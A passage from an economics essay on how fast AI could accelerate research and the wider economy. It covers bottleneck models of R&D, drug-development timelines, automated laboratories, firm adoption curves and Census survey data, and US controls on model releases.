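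Studies of working time have the same weakness. A survey can show that a teacher spends five hours a day in the classroom, but not how many of those hours the pupils need, or how many need a person. These studies could overstate how much work needs a person, because some of the time might be habit, or understate it, because some work that looks like paperwork might depend on a person's judgement.

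In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) are collecting better data on what AI can do by having workers evaluate its output on more than 3,000 tasks from across the labour market. They want to know whether AI's abilities jump suddenly in a few tasks or rise gradually in most. The answer would help replace ChatGPT's guess about the pace of automation. To estimate the share of work that has to stay human, economists would need to find the schools, clinics and repair firms that get the same results with the least human time, and track how far that minimum falls as the tools improve.

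## Would other sciences speed up too?

Research also has weak links. A chemist with an AI system can get a thousand candidate molecules in an afternoon but may still need a month to make ten of them. How much AI speeds up a science depends on how much of the work can be done on a computer and how much the remaining work slows it down.

### Benjamin Jones's model

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, puts this into a model. (He is an economist at Northwestern University, and one of the two Joneses who wrote with Aghion about the cost disease.) The answer for any field depends on the share of research tasks that machines can do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strongly the tasks hold one another back. The rate of progress is

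Ż = ζ · Z^φ · (∫₀¹ r(j)^θ dj)^(1/θ),

where Z is whatever the researchers want to improve, such as survival with a certain cancer, r(j) is the amount of task j that gets done, and ζ is a constant. The exponent φ determines whether past progress makes the next step easier or harder. Bottlenecks enter through θ, which works like ρ in the heating firm's formula. Jones mostly uses θ = −1, or an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

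If coding becomes nearly free, a laboratory can ease bottlenecks elsewhere by spending the savings on experiments. Jones therefore assumes a fixed budget, which the laboratory divides in the best way. Equipment, materials and buildings currently take about a third of R&D spending, and staff take the rest. If AI made all the non-staff inputs infinitely productive, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast. If it could do this for only half of them, because the rest are things like particle accelerators and electricity, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

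Automating researchers' own tasks matters more. The table uses Jones's formula to show how many times faster progress becomes in his example, where machines initially do half of all research tasks and account for a third of the spending.

| Share of researchers' tasks that machines take over | Machines as productive as now | 10 times as productive | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
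| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |
| All | 2.25 | 22.5 | 225 | No limit |

Full automation at today's machine productivity gives the same 2.25 as unlimited productivity with no further automation. Jones uses a tenfold acceleration as the mark of "transformative" AI. Reaching it requires machines to take over slightly more than half of the researchers' tasks, however capable the machines are. These are only the initial gains, and the acceleration fades if ideas get harder to find.

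The ceilings are very sensitive to θ. If θ is −0.5 instead of −1, the ceiling for machines that take over a quarter of researchers' tasks rises from 4 to 8, and the ceiling for 90% rises from 225 to 3,375. Jones's main evidence for −1 is an earlier study in which he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated θ in hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a median of about −1. But they compared teams with different members to estimate it, and a weak co-author may not hold back a paper the way a missing experiment does.

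He also points out that statistical software does in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up to match. That is good evidence against expecting much from one very fast tool. It is weaker evidence about systems that take over many tasks at once, where his own model allows large gains.

### Where the fifteenfold figure comes from

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) gives scenarios ranging from doubled scientific output in some fields to fifteenfold gains in computer science, according to news reports from November 2026. Benjamin Jones, one of its lead authors, and his team sorted about 207,000 research sessions into a catalogue of 7,262 research tasks, surveyed 528 researchers and fed the results into an economic model.

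If researchers made full use of current AI, output would rise to 2.02 times its present level in statistics and 1.96 times in computer science, according to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), a Chinese news report. The same report says AI could take on 27% to 52% of the hours in a new study, with a median of 38%. If AI did every step that isn't physical, output in those two fields would rise 15- or 16-fold. In chemistry and biology, it would rise only three- or fourfold, as EconoTimes reported in *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026).

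If researchers' hours were the only limit, removing 52% of them would let the same people finish about 2.1 times as many studies. A fifteenfold gain would mean that about 7% of the hours remained, and a three- or fourfold gain would mean that 25% to 33% remained. So most of the gap between computer science and chemistry could come from a fairly small difference in how much of the work must be done by hand.

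According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), Anthropic's researchers present these as scenarios built on assumptions, not predictions. Language models produced most of the measurements, and the program that sorted the sessions identified the right task in 69% of test cases and the right field in 83%. Use also didn't match how researchers spend their time. Gathering data takes 28.6% of research time but accounted for under 12% of the sessions, while writing takes 16% of the time but accounted for 32% of the sessions in Claude's general-purpose apps.

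### When researchers get the tools

The results of a randomised trial are less encouraging. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a trial of researchers who had not yet adopted coding agents, 400 of whom received free access to Claude Code for two months. Over half a year, this group began 14% more empirical projects than the control group but did not submit or post more papers.

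Six months is short for social science, so some of those papers may still appear. The groups also differed only modestly in their use of AI. For example, 42% of the researchers with free access used it for analysis, compared with 35% of the control group. Even so, the trial is a useful check on studies that compare people who chose to use AI with people who did not. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites one such study, by Hao and colleagues, which found that natural scientists who adopted AI publish about three times as many papers. That gap may exist because productive scientists are quicker to try new tools.

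A bottleneck would produce more projects but no more papers, and scientists describe the same thing. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed more than 600 scientists for *AI in Science* (2026) and found that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week and that the backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), the same survey found that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it verifying AI output.

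AI may also change which projects people choose. Hao and colleagues found that the range of topics shrank by 4.6% as AI spread. In a model by Bazzichi and colleagues, heavy automation helps a firm's rivals replace its products sooner, which can lead the firm to prefer small, safe improvements over radical ones.

### A theorem on its way to a refinery

Mathematics has almost no physical steps. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) points out that the search for a proof and the decisive check can both run at machine speed. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released AI solutions to what the optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in her field. Huiberts describes one of them, a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026).

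Linear programming finds the best plan when the goal and all the constraints are simple sums, such as the cheapest way for a refinery to blend crude oils. A polynomial algorithm takes a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Older polynomial methods needed more steps when the input numbers had more digits, but the new algorithm's step count depends only on the number of variables and constraints.

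This makes little difference to the refinery yet, because its figures have few digits and its software already solves large problems with methods that work well in practice. The fixed power can also be too high for an algorithm to be practical. At a million billion steps a second, a hypothetical algorithm that needed n⁵ steps would take more than 300 years to solve a problem with 100,000 variables.

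Somebody has to find a version of the algorithm whose running time grows as a low power of the problem's size, keep rounding errors from spoiling the answers and beat existing software on real problems. Software companies then have to build it into their products. In 1979, for example, Leonid Khachiyan published the first polynomial algorithm for linear programming, but it was too slow for practical use. Industry benefited from a different method, which Narendra Karmarkar published in 1984. AI could shorten that kind of gap, since most of the remaining work is programming and testing. But existing software already finds the refinery's cheapest blend, so a faster algorithm would save computing time and allow bigger or more frequent plans without making that blend any cheaper.

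Choosing worthwhile questions is another limit, even where everything happens on a computer. The physicist Matthew Schwartz used Claude to build a toolkit for exact calculations, and Claude then found uses for it in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. In *Claude-shaped science* (2026), Schwartz says these links were often correct but scientifically unremarkable until specialists steered the work. Checking results is also hard. In *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), AI agents tried to reproduce published papers from several disciplines, and the best system passed the 90% mark on only 13 of 93 tasks. It scored 73% on modelling and 53% on validation.

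### An enzyme with no known job

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted for editing genes. The search took roughly 20,000 agent-hours, or ten years of full-time work if an agent does as much in an hour as a person. As of early October, nobody knew what the system did, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026).

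To find out, biologists have to produce the proteins, work out what they cut or bind, and test whether they function in other cells. Most enzymes never become a product. Researchers noticed CRISPR's odd repeats in bacterial DNA in 1987 and turned the system into an editing tool in 2012, and regulators approved the first treatment in 2023. A faster database search would have saved little of that time.

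Credit for the result is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his former team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought a more likely explanation was that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told *The New York Times* that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

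How much time AI saved depends on what people had already done. If the Copenhagen team already had the result, the agents saved only the months the team still needed to publish it. If people at Anthropic narrowed the search beforehand, the 21 hours don't include their work.

### One drug from target to patient

Drug development has the best records of what happens after a discovery. Suppose a company wants a pill for a lung disease. It picks a target, usually a protein that seems to drive the disease. It then looks for molecules that act on the target, refines the best ones and tests them in animals. Phase I trials check safety in a small group of people, Phase II trials look for signs that the drug works, and Phase III trials compare it with a placebo or existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. A regulator then reviews the evidence.

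The costs below, and all the figures for the laboratory stages, come from *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010), by Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly. The durations and success rates for trials and review come from *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors* (2021), by the trade association BIO and its partners, which covers 2011 to 2020. The costs are old and leave out the cost of capital, so their relative sizes are more reliable than the totals.

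| Stage | Years | Share that succeed | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find molecules that act on the target | 1.0 | 80% | $1 million |
| Narrow them down | 1.5 | 75% | $2.5 million |
| Refine the best into a candidate drug | 2.0 | 85% | $10 million |
| Test in animals | 1.0 | 69% | $5 million |
| Phase I | 2.3 | 52% | $15 million |
| Phase II | 3.6 | 29% | $40 million |
| Phase III | 3.3 | 58% | $150 million |
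| Regulator's review | 1.3 | 91% | $40 million |

The whole process takes 16 years. If AI made the first three stages instant and changed nothing else, the process would take 11.5 years, or 28% less time.

Most of the cost of a new drug comes from failures. Only about 8% of the drugs that enter Phase I win approval, so a company has to start almost 13 for each success. On these figures, an approved drug costs about $1.2 billion including failures, and making the first three stages free would reduce that to about $880 million. If AI also doubled the success rate in Phase II, the cost would fall to about $600 million. The same budget would then produce twice as many drugs, but each would still take 11.5 years. Even if no drug ever failed, an approval would cost about $250 million and take just as long.

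Better success rates are therefore worth more than faster discovery, but there is little evidence that AI produces them. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, counted 21 successes among 24 AI-discovered drugs that had completed Phase I, far above the usual rate. In Phase II, the harder test, four of ten succeeded. If AI made no difference, at least four of ten drugs would still succeed about a third of the time.

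The most interesting individual result is for rentosertib, a drug for the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to find both the drug's target and the molecule. In a Phase II trial with 71 patients, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more on average after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Each group had only about 18 patients, so a much larger trial has to confirm the result.

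Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug designed with heavy use of computer simulation, got further. In December 2025 its owner, Takeda, reported success in two Phase III trials. But its target was already well known, and another company already sold a drug that acted on it. This fits a pattern that Bazzichi and colleagues report from earlier studies, in which AI speeds up drug discovery most for drugs of medium novelty.

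Trials can go faster than they usually do. The first Covid-19 vaccines took less than a year because companies ran stages in parallel, governments paid in advance and so many people were catching the disease that results came quickly. But a trial of whether a pill slows a lung disease over two years takes at least two years. AI could help by choosing patients more carefully or finding early signs that predict the outcome, but proving that those signs are reliable also takes trials.

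### Laboratories that run themselves

Automated laboratories try to speed up the physical steps. Software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the result determines the next one. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski and colleagues (2023) reported that one such laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the results and concluded that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials, and that many of the products were probably versions of known compounds. The robots worked quickly, but the automated analysis of their products was unreliable.

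In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 reactions for a robotic laboratory and reduced the cost of making a protein outside living cells by 40%. People still prepared and loaded the materials. The task suited automation because each reaction was small and the equipment could measure the yield directly.

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that AI systems could order such experiments as a service from outside laboratories, much as drug companies already hire contractors. It predicts that fields will speed up at different rates, depending on how well they can automate checking results. For now the effect is small. Hall (2026) reported in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI is helping less in the laboratory than elsewhere in research.

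### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Using the ideas equation with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, they calculate that fitting a century of progress into a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold. In their conservative scenario, once AI matches human researchers, its total research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in ten years. That would be enough for more than three centuries of progress.

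Because research also needs experiments and equipment, they treat cognitive work as 70% of the research input and everything else as 30%. They raise the effort required to 10,000-fold, which is still well below what they expect to be available. They also argue that enormous amounts of thought would make each experiment more informative, that simulations could replace some experiments, and that investors would pay for many more laboratories.

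The speedup depends heavily on the formula that combines the 70% for thinking and the 30% for experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse use an elasticity of substitution of one, so enough thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments. With Jones's value of 0.5, even unlimited thinking would make progress only 3.3 times as fast if laboratories stayed the same size, or about 11 times as fast if all the money saved on thinking went into physical research.

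An elevenfold speedup would not last long enough to produce a century of progress in a decade. With MacAskill and Moorhouse's value of β, a century of progress makes ideas so much harder to find that the same research effort produces growth at about a twentieth of the original rate. Physical research would therefore have to keep expanding very quickly throughout the decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse also report an objection from Philip Trammell that even a ten-million-fold increase might fall short if extra researchers run out of useful work to do in parallel.

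MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could produce a century's worth of progress even if medicine made none. Jones thinks bottlenecks apply twice, within each field and then, through the cost disease, across the economy. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly concede this in a footnote, noting that a sector can shrink as its productivity rises. The linear programming algorithm is a small example of such a bottleneck. It may be a century's worth of progress on its problem, but it leaves the refinery's pipes unchanged.

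Both sides cite AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratory methods would have needed 80 years to produce what AlphaFold did in one. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the San Francisco Federal Reserve, Jones (2026) calls it a huge achievement but says it won't make cancer drug discovery ten times as fast, because finding a protein's shape is an early step in a long process. Both can be right. Hill and Stein found that basic research increased on proteins whose structures had previously been unknown, so the predictions did advance science.

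At today's pace, a drug that AI discovered on the first day of the decade would reach patients about a year and a half after the decade ended. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that fixed delays of a few years would delay the acceleration rather than prevent it. This is fair, since companies can test many drugs at the same time. But even if no drug ever failed, ten times as many approvals would require about five times as many Phase III trials as companies run now, each with its own hundreds or thousands of patients.

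## How quickly do firms put new AI to use?

Firms usually take years to adopt a new technology, and longer to change their work enough to profit from it. A firm has to hear about the technology, try it on a small scale, decide whether the gain is worth the cost, and then reorganise its work around it. Other firms often wait to see the results before they start. Better AI could shorten all of these steps or hardly any, depending on how much of the delay comes from the technology rather than the firms.

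### The S-shaped curve

The share of firms using a new technology usually follows an S-shaped curve. It rises slowly while few owners have seen the technology work, quickly once most of them know somebody who uses it, and slowly again when only the firms with least to gain are left. Economists often describe this with the logistic formula

p = K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt))),

where p is the share using the technology in year t, K is the ceiling, a sets the starting date and b sets the speed. If everyone eventually adopts (K = 1), the ratio of users to non-users grows by the same factor every year.

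Suppose 10 of 1,000 heating-repair firms use a new diagnosis tool, and the ratio of firms that use it to firms that don't triples every year. After one year 29 firms use it, after three years 214, after five years 711 and after seven years 957.

The classic study of such curves, *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960), examined how hybrid seed spread across the United States from the 1930s and found that profit explained most of the differences between regions. Farmers in parts of Iowa had planted a tenth of their corn land with hybrids by 1936, while those in parts of Alabama did not reach that share until after 1948. The South lagged partly because breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality, and good ones for the South appeared only in the mid-1940s.

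Once the seed was available, the speed of adoption still varied. With a slope (b) of 1, adoption in a region rises from 12% to 88% in four years, and with a slope of 0.5 it takes eight. Hybrids raised yields by 15 to 20% almost everywhere, but a 20% gain is ten extra bushels an acre on land that yields 50 and only four on land that yields 20. Farmers on the better land switched faster. The ceiling on adoption varied too, from nearly 100% in the main corn states to between 30% and 60% in the dry west of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota. Farmers who switched planted hybrids on only a small part of their land the first time.

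### Old factories and late countries

Electric power spread more slowly than hybrid corn because the old equipment still worked. The economist Paul David described the delay in a 1990 essay, which Pethokoukis (2023) summarises in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*. Edison's light bulb dates from 1879, but in 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, and they did not reach half until the 1920s.

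At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power through the building. The larger gains came from putting a separate motor on each machine, which let firms build lighter, single-storey factories. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, concludes that the extra output from the same labour and capital mattered more than the energy saved. But few owners could justify scrapping a steam-age factory that still worked to get these gains. Industry also needed architects and engineers with experience of the new designs, which they could gain only by building such factories.

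*General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for more than 25 years, then by about 6% a year from 1919 to 1929.

Delays across countries have been even longer. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, though the lag was shorter for newer technologies. Differences in adoption explained at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

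AI has largely avoided the first part of this lag, the delay before a technology reaches a country, since people in most countries could open a ChatGPT account within months of its release. But in later work, Comin and Martí Mestieri found that poor countries had been catching up in how soon they got new technologies while falling further behind in how much they used them.

### The productivity J-curve

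Reorganising a firm can lower its measured productivity before raising it. *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, describes this pattern. Much of the investment that reorganising requires is staff time. National accounts count those hours as an input but mostly leave out the lasting value they create, so productivity looks worse than it is. When the investment later pays off, productivity looks better than it is, because the accounts count the extra output but not the capital that helped produce it.

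Suppose each heating firm loses a tenth of its output in the year it adopts the tool, because staff are busy reorganising, and produces 15% more in every later year than it did before adopting. If the firms are of equal size and follow the adoption curve above, the whole industry's output changes as follows.

| Year | Firms using the tool (of 1,000) | Industry output compared with before |
|---|---|---|
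| 0 | 10 | −0.1% |
| 1 | 29 | 0.0% |
| 2 | 83 | −0.1% |
| 3 | 214 | −0.1% |
| 4 | 450 | +0.9% |
| 5 | 711 | +4.1% |
| 6 | 880 | +9.0% |
| 7 | 957 | +12.4% |

After three years, a fifth of the firms use a tool that will eventually raise their output by 15%, but the industry's figures show no gain. While adoption is growing fast, new adopters' losses cancel out earlier adopters' gains.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimate that counting the hidden investment related to computers and software would have put the level of US TFP 15.9% above the official figure by the end of 2017. The economist Michael Spence expects AI to follow the same pattern, and argues in a 2025 column on AI investment that the eventual gain depends more on adoption across the economy than on better models.

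The J-curve can also be used to excuse a technology that will never pay off, which looks the same in its early years as one that will. That explanation becomes less convincing if firms that reorganised several years ago still perform no better than similar firms that didn't.

### Who uses AI now

The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of employers every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of firms had used it in at least one business function from November 2025 to January 2026. Weighting firms by number of employees raises the figure to 32%, because large firms are more likely to use AI. Firms with 250 or more staff make up 0.9% of US firms but have 56.2% of the employees, according to TechInformed.

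The share of firms has since risen to 25.0%, in the survey for the two weeks to 1 November 2026. That figure comes from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's table of the Census data. (The Census Bureau had just reworded the question to ask about "Super Intelligence", following an executive order. The last reading with the old wording was 24.6%.)

Large firms use AI more than small ones, but adoption does not rise steadily with size. In averages of the six surveys up to early October, Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, finds that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with 21.1% of those with five to nine and 23.3% of those with one to four. The differences between sectors are larger. In early May, the rate was 39.7% in information, 33.9% in finance and about 14% in retail, according to the U.S. Census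 Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Health care is a little above the national average, though nursing homes and other residential facilities use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices.

A logistic curve through the readings with the old wording has a slope of about 0.5, the same as Griliches's eight-year example. At that rate, half of US firms would use AI around the end of 2028 and 88% by late 2032. This projection assumes that every firm will eventually adopt AI, and it extrapolates from only ten months of readings.

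Figures from other surveys are much higher. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) attributes most of the gap to whom the surveys cover and what they count as adoption. The table adds two more surveys, from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) and *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026).

| What it measures | Period | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms that used AI in the past two weeks | To 1 November 2026 | 25.0% | Kent Applied |
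| US individuals who use generative AI for work | November 2025 | About 41% | Allen |
| Businesses in the payment company Ramp's data that paid for AI that month | September 2026 | 55.9% | Benaich |
| Firms using AI, according to executives in four rich countries | Published early 2026 | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
| Organisations using AI regularly, according to McKinsey's respondents worldwide | May–June 2026 | Nearly 90% | Benaich |

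The Census figure is the best guide to US firms in general because its sample represents all of them, whereas more than a third of McKinsey's respondents work at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue.

### A firm that uses AI may use very little

In all of these figures, a firm counts as a user whether it has automated its whole back office or has one clerk who drafts emails with a chatbot. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of the firms using AI applied it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Nearly two-thirds used generative AI for three or fewer kinds of task.

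Many more British firms now use AI, but they still use few AI tools on average. The share of firms with ten or more staff that use AI rose from 12% in late 2023 to 35% in mid-2026, according to CMS's *Rising AI Optimism, Untapped Potential* (2026). Over about the same period, the average number of AI tools in use rose only from 1.4 to 1.6, according to Hale's *New data claims small businesses haven't expanded their use of AI* (2026).

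The share of firms that use AI can be far from the share of work that involves it, as a rough calculation shows. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. US firms that use AI employ 32% of workers. If all of those workers used AI as much as the executives did, it would be involved in about 1.2% of all working hours.

That figure would miss people who use AI at work without their firm having adopted it. Bonney and colleagues found workers using AI in 23% of firms, more than the 18% that reported using it in a business function. Hours at the keyboard are also a poor measure of agents' work, because agents can work all night after one instruction. If agents become common outside AI laboratories, surveys will need to measure how much finished work they produce.

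### What it costs to fit AI to a firm

Much of the cost of a new AI system comes from adapting it to one firm's records, software and standards. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) treats this as a fixed cost that nobody can observe directly. Large firms have an advantage partly because they can spread this cost over more work.

Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* identifies 414 tasks in the US economy that computer vision, software that inspects images, could take over. It compares the price of a sufficiently accurate system with the wages the system would save. It estimates that only 23% of the pay for those tasks goes to work worth automating, and that even a company with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work.

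Their example is a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 and spend 6% of their time checking ingredients. Automating the checks would save at most $14,400 a year, far less than a system would cost. The bakery might save even less, because the freed time adds up to less than a third of one job and is spread over five people. The owner can't dismiss anyone and has to find them other work for that time.

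These estimates assume a firm must train a vision model for each task. General-purpose models can now inspect a photograph when given written instructions, which removes much of the expense of training, and automated AI research could reduce it further. The bakery would still need cameras, a connection to its ordering system and someone to deal with bad flour.

Selling the same system to a whole industry spreads its cost across many firms. According to Brookings, at competitive prices this would make it worthwhile to automate visual tasks that account for up to 88% of the pay for such tasks. Spence suggests that AI would reach customers fastest through companies whose software they already use. The heating firm would then get its diagnosis tool as an update to its scheduling program, and many of its rivals would get it the same week.

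Knowledge of how to use the tool may spread more slowly. Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates argue that ideas now spread less easily from the most productive American firms to the rest. In their model, followers who can't copy the leaders fall behind, the leaders face less competition and charge more, and fewer new firms enter. The Economic Innovation Group points out that these results match the trends of recent decades. But Akcigit and Ates infer the slowdown from those trends rather than from observing ideas as they spread, and other causes could contribute to the pattern. If they are right, an AI model that anyone can rent may still help the leaders most, because they have the clean records and reorganised work that make it useful.

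### Could AI install itself?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that integration problems would largely disappear once AI could work as a "drop-in remote worker". A firm that hires a clerk provides a login to its existing software, and the clerk becomes useful within weeks by reading old emails and asking colleagues questions. An AI system that could do the same would need no special connection to the stockroom database, because it could open the program and read the screen. He expected AI's economic effects to arrive suddenly as a result, because companies would still be struggling to integrate weaker systems when the better ones appeared.

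Such a system could also make much of the complementary investment itself. It could reconcile the heating firm's ten years of stock records overnight, write instructions for the staff and run the new schedule alongside the old one for a month to show the owner the difference. Electrification was delayed while a generation of engineers learned the new factory designs, but AI that had reorganised one repair firm could apply the lessons to thousands of others at once. Griliches found that farmers switched faster where the gain was larger, which suggests that firms would adopt more capable AI faster because it offers a larger gain.

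*AI as Normal Technology* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, 2025) makes the opposite case, that people and organisations set the pace of adoption. Someone still has to count the pumps when the stock records are wrong. Technicians may distrust a schedule they didn't make, and the owner has to decide whether to give an AI system the company's bank login, even where the law allows it. A human clerk, by contrast, has references and can be fired. Companies have hired remote workers for decades and still don't find it easy to give them work that depends on unwritten knowledge.

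Rapid progress can even delay adoption. Suppose the bakery's system costs $50,000 this year and will cost half as much next year. Waiting saves $25,000 on the system and forgoes at most $14,400 in wage savings, so the owner should wait. Firms with little to gain have a good reason to put off buying as long as prices keep falling this fast.

The Census data offer some support for a speed-up. With neighbouring surveys averaged to reduce noise, AI use rose by about 2.3 percentage points from late November to mid-April and by 4.4 points from then to mid-September. An S-curve with a constant slope would have risen by only about 2.7 points in the second period. Firms also underestimated their own adoption, which they had previously predicted well, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). In the surveys from December to early May, no more than 23% expected to be using AI within six months, but by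 November 25.0% were using it.

More capable agents released during those months may have caused the increase, but publicity, lower prices or AI features in existing software could also have contributed. The 4.4-point increase was small given how much AI improved over the same period, when the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose severalfold.

The gap between large and small firms is harder to explain if AI installs itself. Small firms rarely have technical staff, so they should benefit most from a system that needs no installation. But use among firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 30% in February to 40.7% in October, while the rate for all firms, averaged the same way, rose from about 18% to 23%. Large firms may have more work for agents to do, but small firms show no sign yet of catching up.

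AI will probably shorten the steps done on a computer, such as connecting software, tidying records and training staff, well before it shortens the others. That would help an accounting firm more than a heating firm, and owners' reluctance to hand over control would account for more of the remaining delay.

### Replacing slow firms

AI use can spread even if slow firms don't change, as long as faster firms take their customers. A new repair company could have AI answer the phone, diagnose faults and stock the vans from its first day, because it would have no old records to clean up or habits to break. New factories had the same advantage during electrification. Yotzov and colleagues find that younger firms use AI more. In the US, the smallest firms use AI more than slightly larger ones, which is also consistent with this advantage, although many of the smallest may be consultants or designers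 whose work suits AI.

New firms usually take a long time to change an economy. US firms in their first year employ only about 2% of private-sector workers. At that rate, entrants would need roughly ten years to reach a fifth of employment even if none shrank or closed, and many do close. Akcigit and Ates also report that fewer firms are entering than in the past.

AI-run firms might grow by renting more compute instead of hiring. In the model by Imas and colleagues, AI-only firms can suddenly undercut human ones once agents coordinate well enough. This is most plausible for services delivered entirely online, such as translation or bookkeeping, where a customer can switch in an afternoon. A new heating company, by contrast, would have to hire technicians away from existing companies, so it could grow only as fast as it found them.

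### How to tell

To test whether AI can install itself, researchers could give the same agent to several hundred similar small firms, let it set itself up at half of them, and pay consultants to install it at the other half. If output per worker rose as much and as soon at the firms without consultants, integration would no longer be a serious obstacle. Repeating the trial with each new generation of models would show whether the time from purchase to higher output was falling.

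Ordinary statistics could help sooner. Self-installing AI should narrow the gap in AI use between large and small firms and lead each firm to use AI for more functions. It should also reduce the hours AI companies' engineers spend at customers' offices per sale, which those companies could publish now. For new firms, the share of sales going to companies less than five years old is more informative than the number of start-ups. Researchers could compare that share between industries that work online and those that need physical equipment such as vans.

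## How do laws, standards and public consent set the pace?

A firm that has the money for AI and the will to reorganise may still need permission. Governments and voters can delay the release of a model, its use in regulated work, or the construction of a data centre. The delays range from the weeks that US controls added to model releases in 2026 to the years it will take to replace the cryptography that protects the internet.

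### Releasing a model

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order for a "voluntary framework" that gives the US government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, and Just Security, a legal publication, argues that a mandatory framework would need a basis in statute. But on 12 June the administration used export controls to force Anthropic to pull its two most powerful models from the market, Lee reports in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026). Later that month OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted customers at the government's request. In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* described the result as licensing in practice.

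Anthropic's models returned on 1 July, so customers lost 19 days, a short time compared with the years firms take to adopt a technology. A fixed delay also doesn't change the growth rate. If every model came out 30 days late, the economy would run a month behind where it would otherwise have been. Even if all growth came from new models, output would be lower by about 0.2% at 2% annual growth, or about 2% at 30% growth.

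Release controls also have little direct effect on AI R&D automation, because developers use their models internally first. Chan and colleagues point out that existing reporting rules cover this internal use poorly. A long delay in releases would therefore keep better AI from hospitals and haulage firms while developers continued to use it, although the developers would lose revenue that pays for compute.

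The order targets the cybersecurity risks of the most advanced models, according to the Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders, and early access gives defenders time to fix the worst flaws. The way the government has used its powers is harder to justify. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, reports that officials finalised the framework in early August but declined to publish it. Developers can't plan around rules they can't read the way they could around a 30-day review.

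### Using AI for regulated work

In Britain, anyone paid to work on a gas boiler has to be on the Gas Safe Register. If the heating firm operated there, it would have to send a registered engineer even if a robot could fit the part. The rule protects households from explosions and carbon monoxide, and it also makes the repair a weak link by law.

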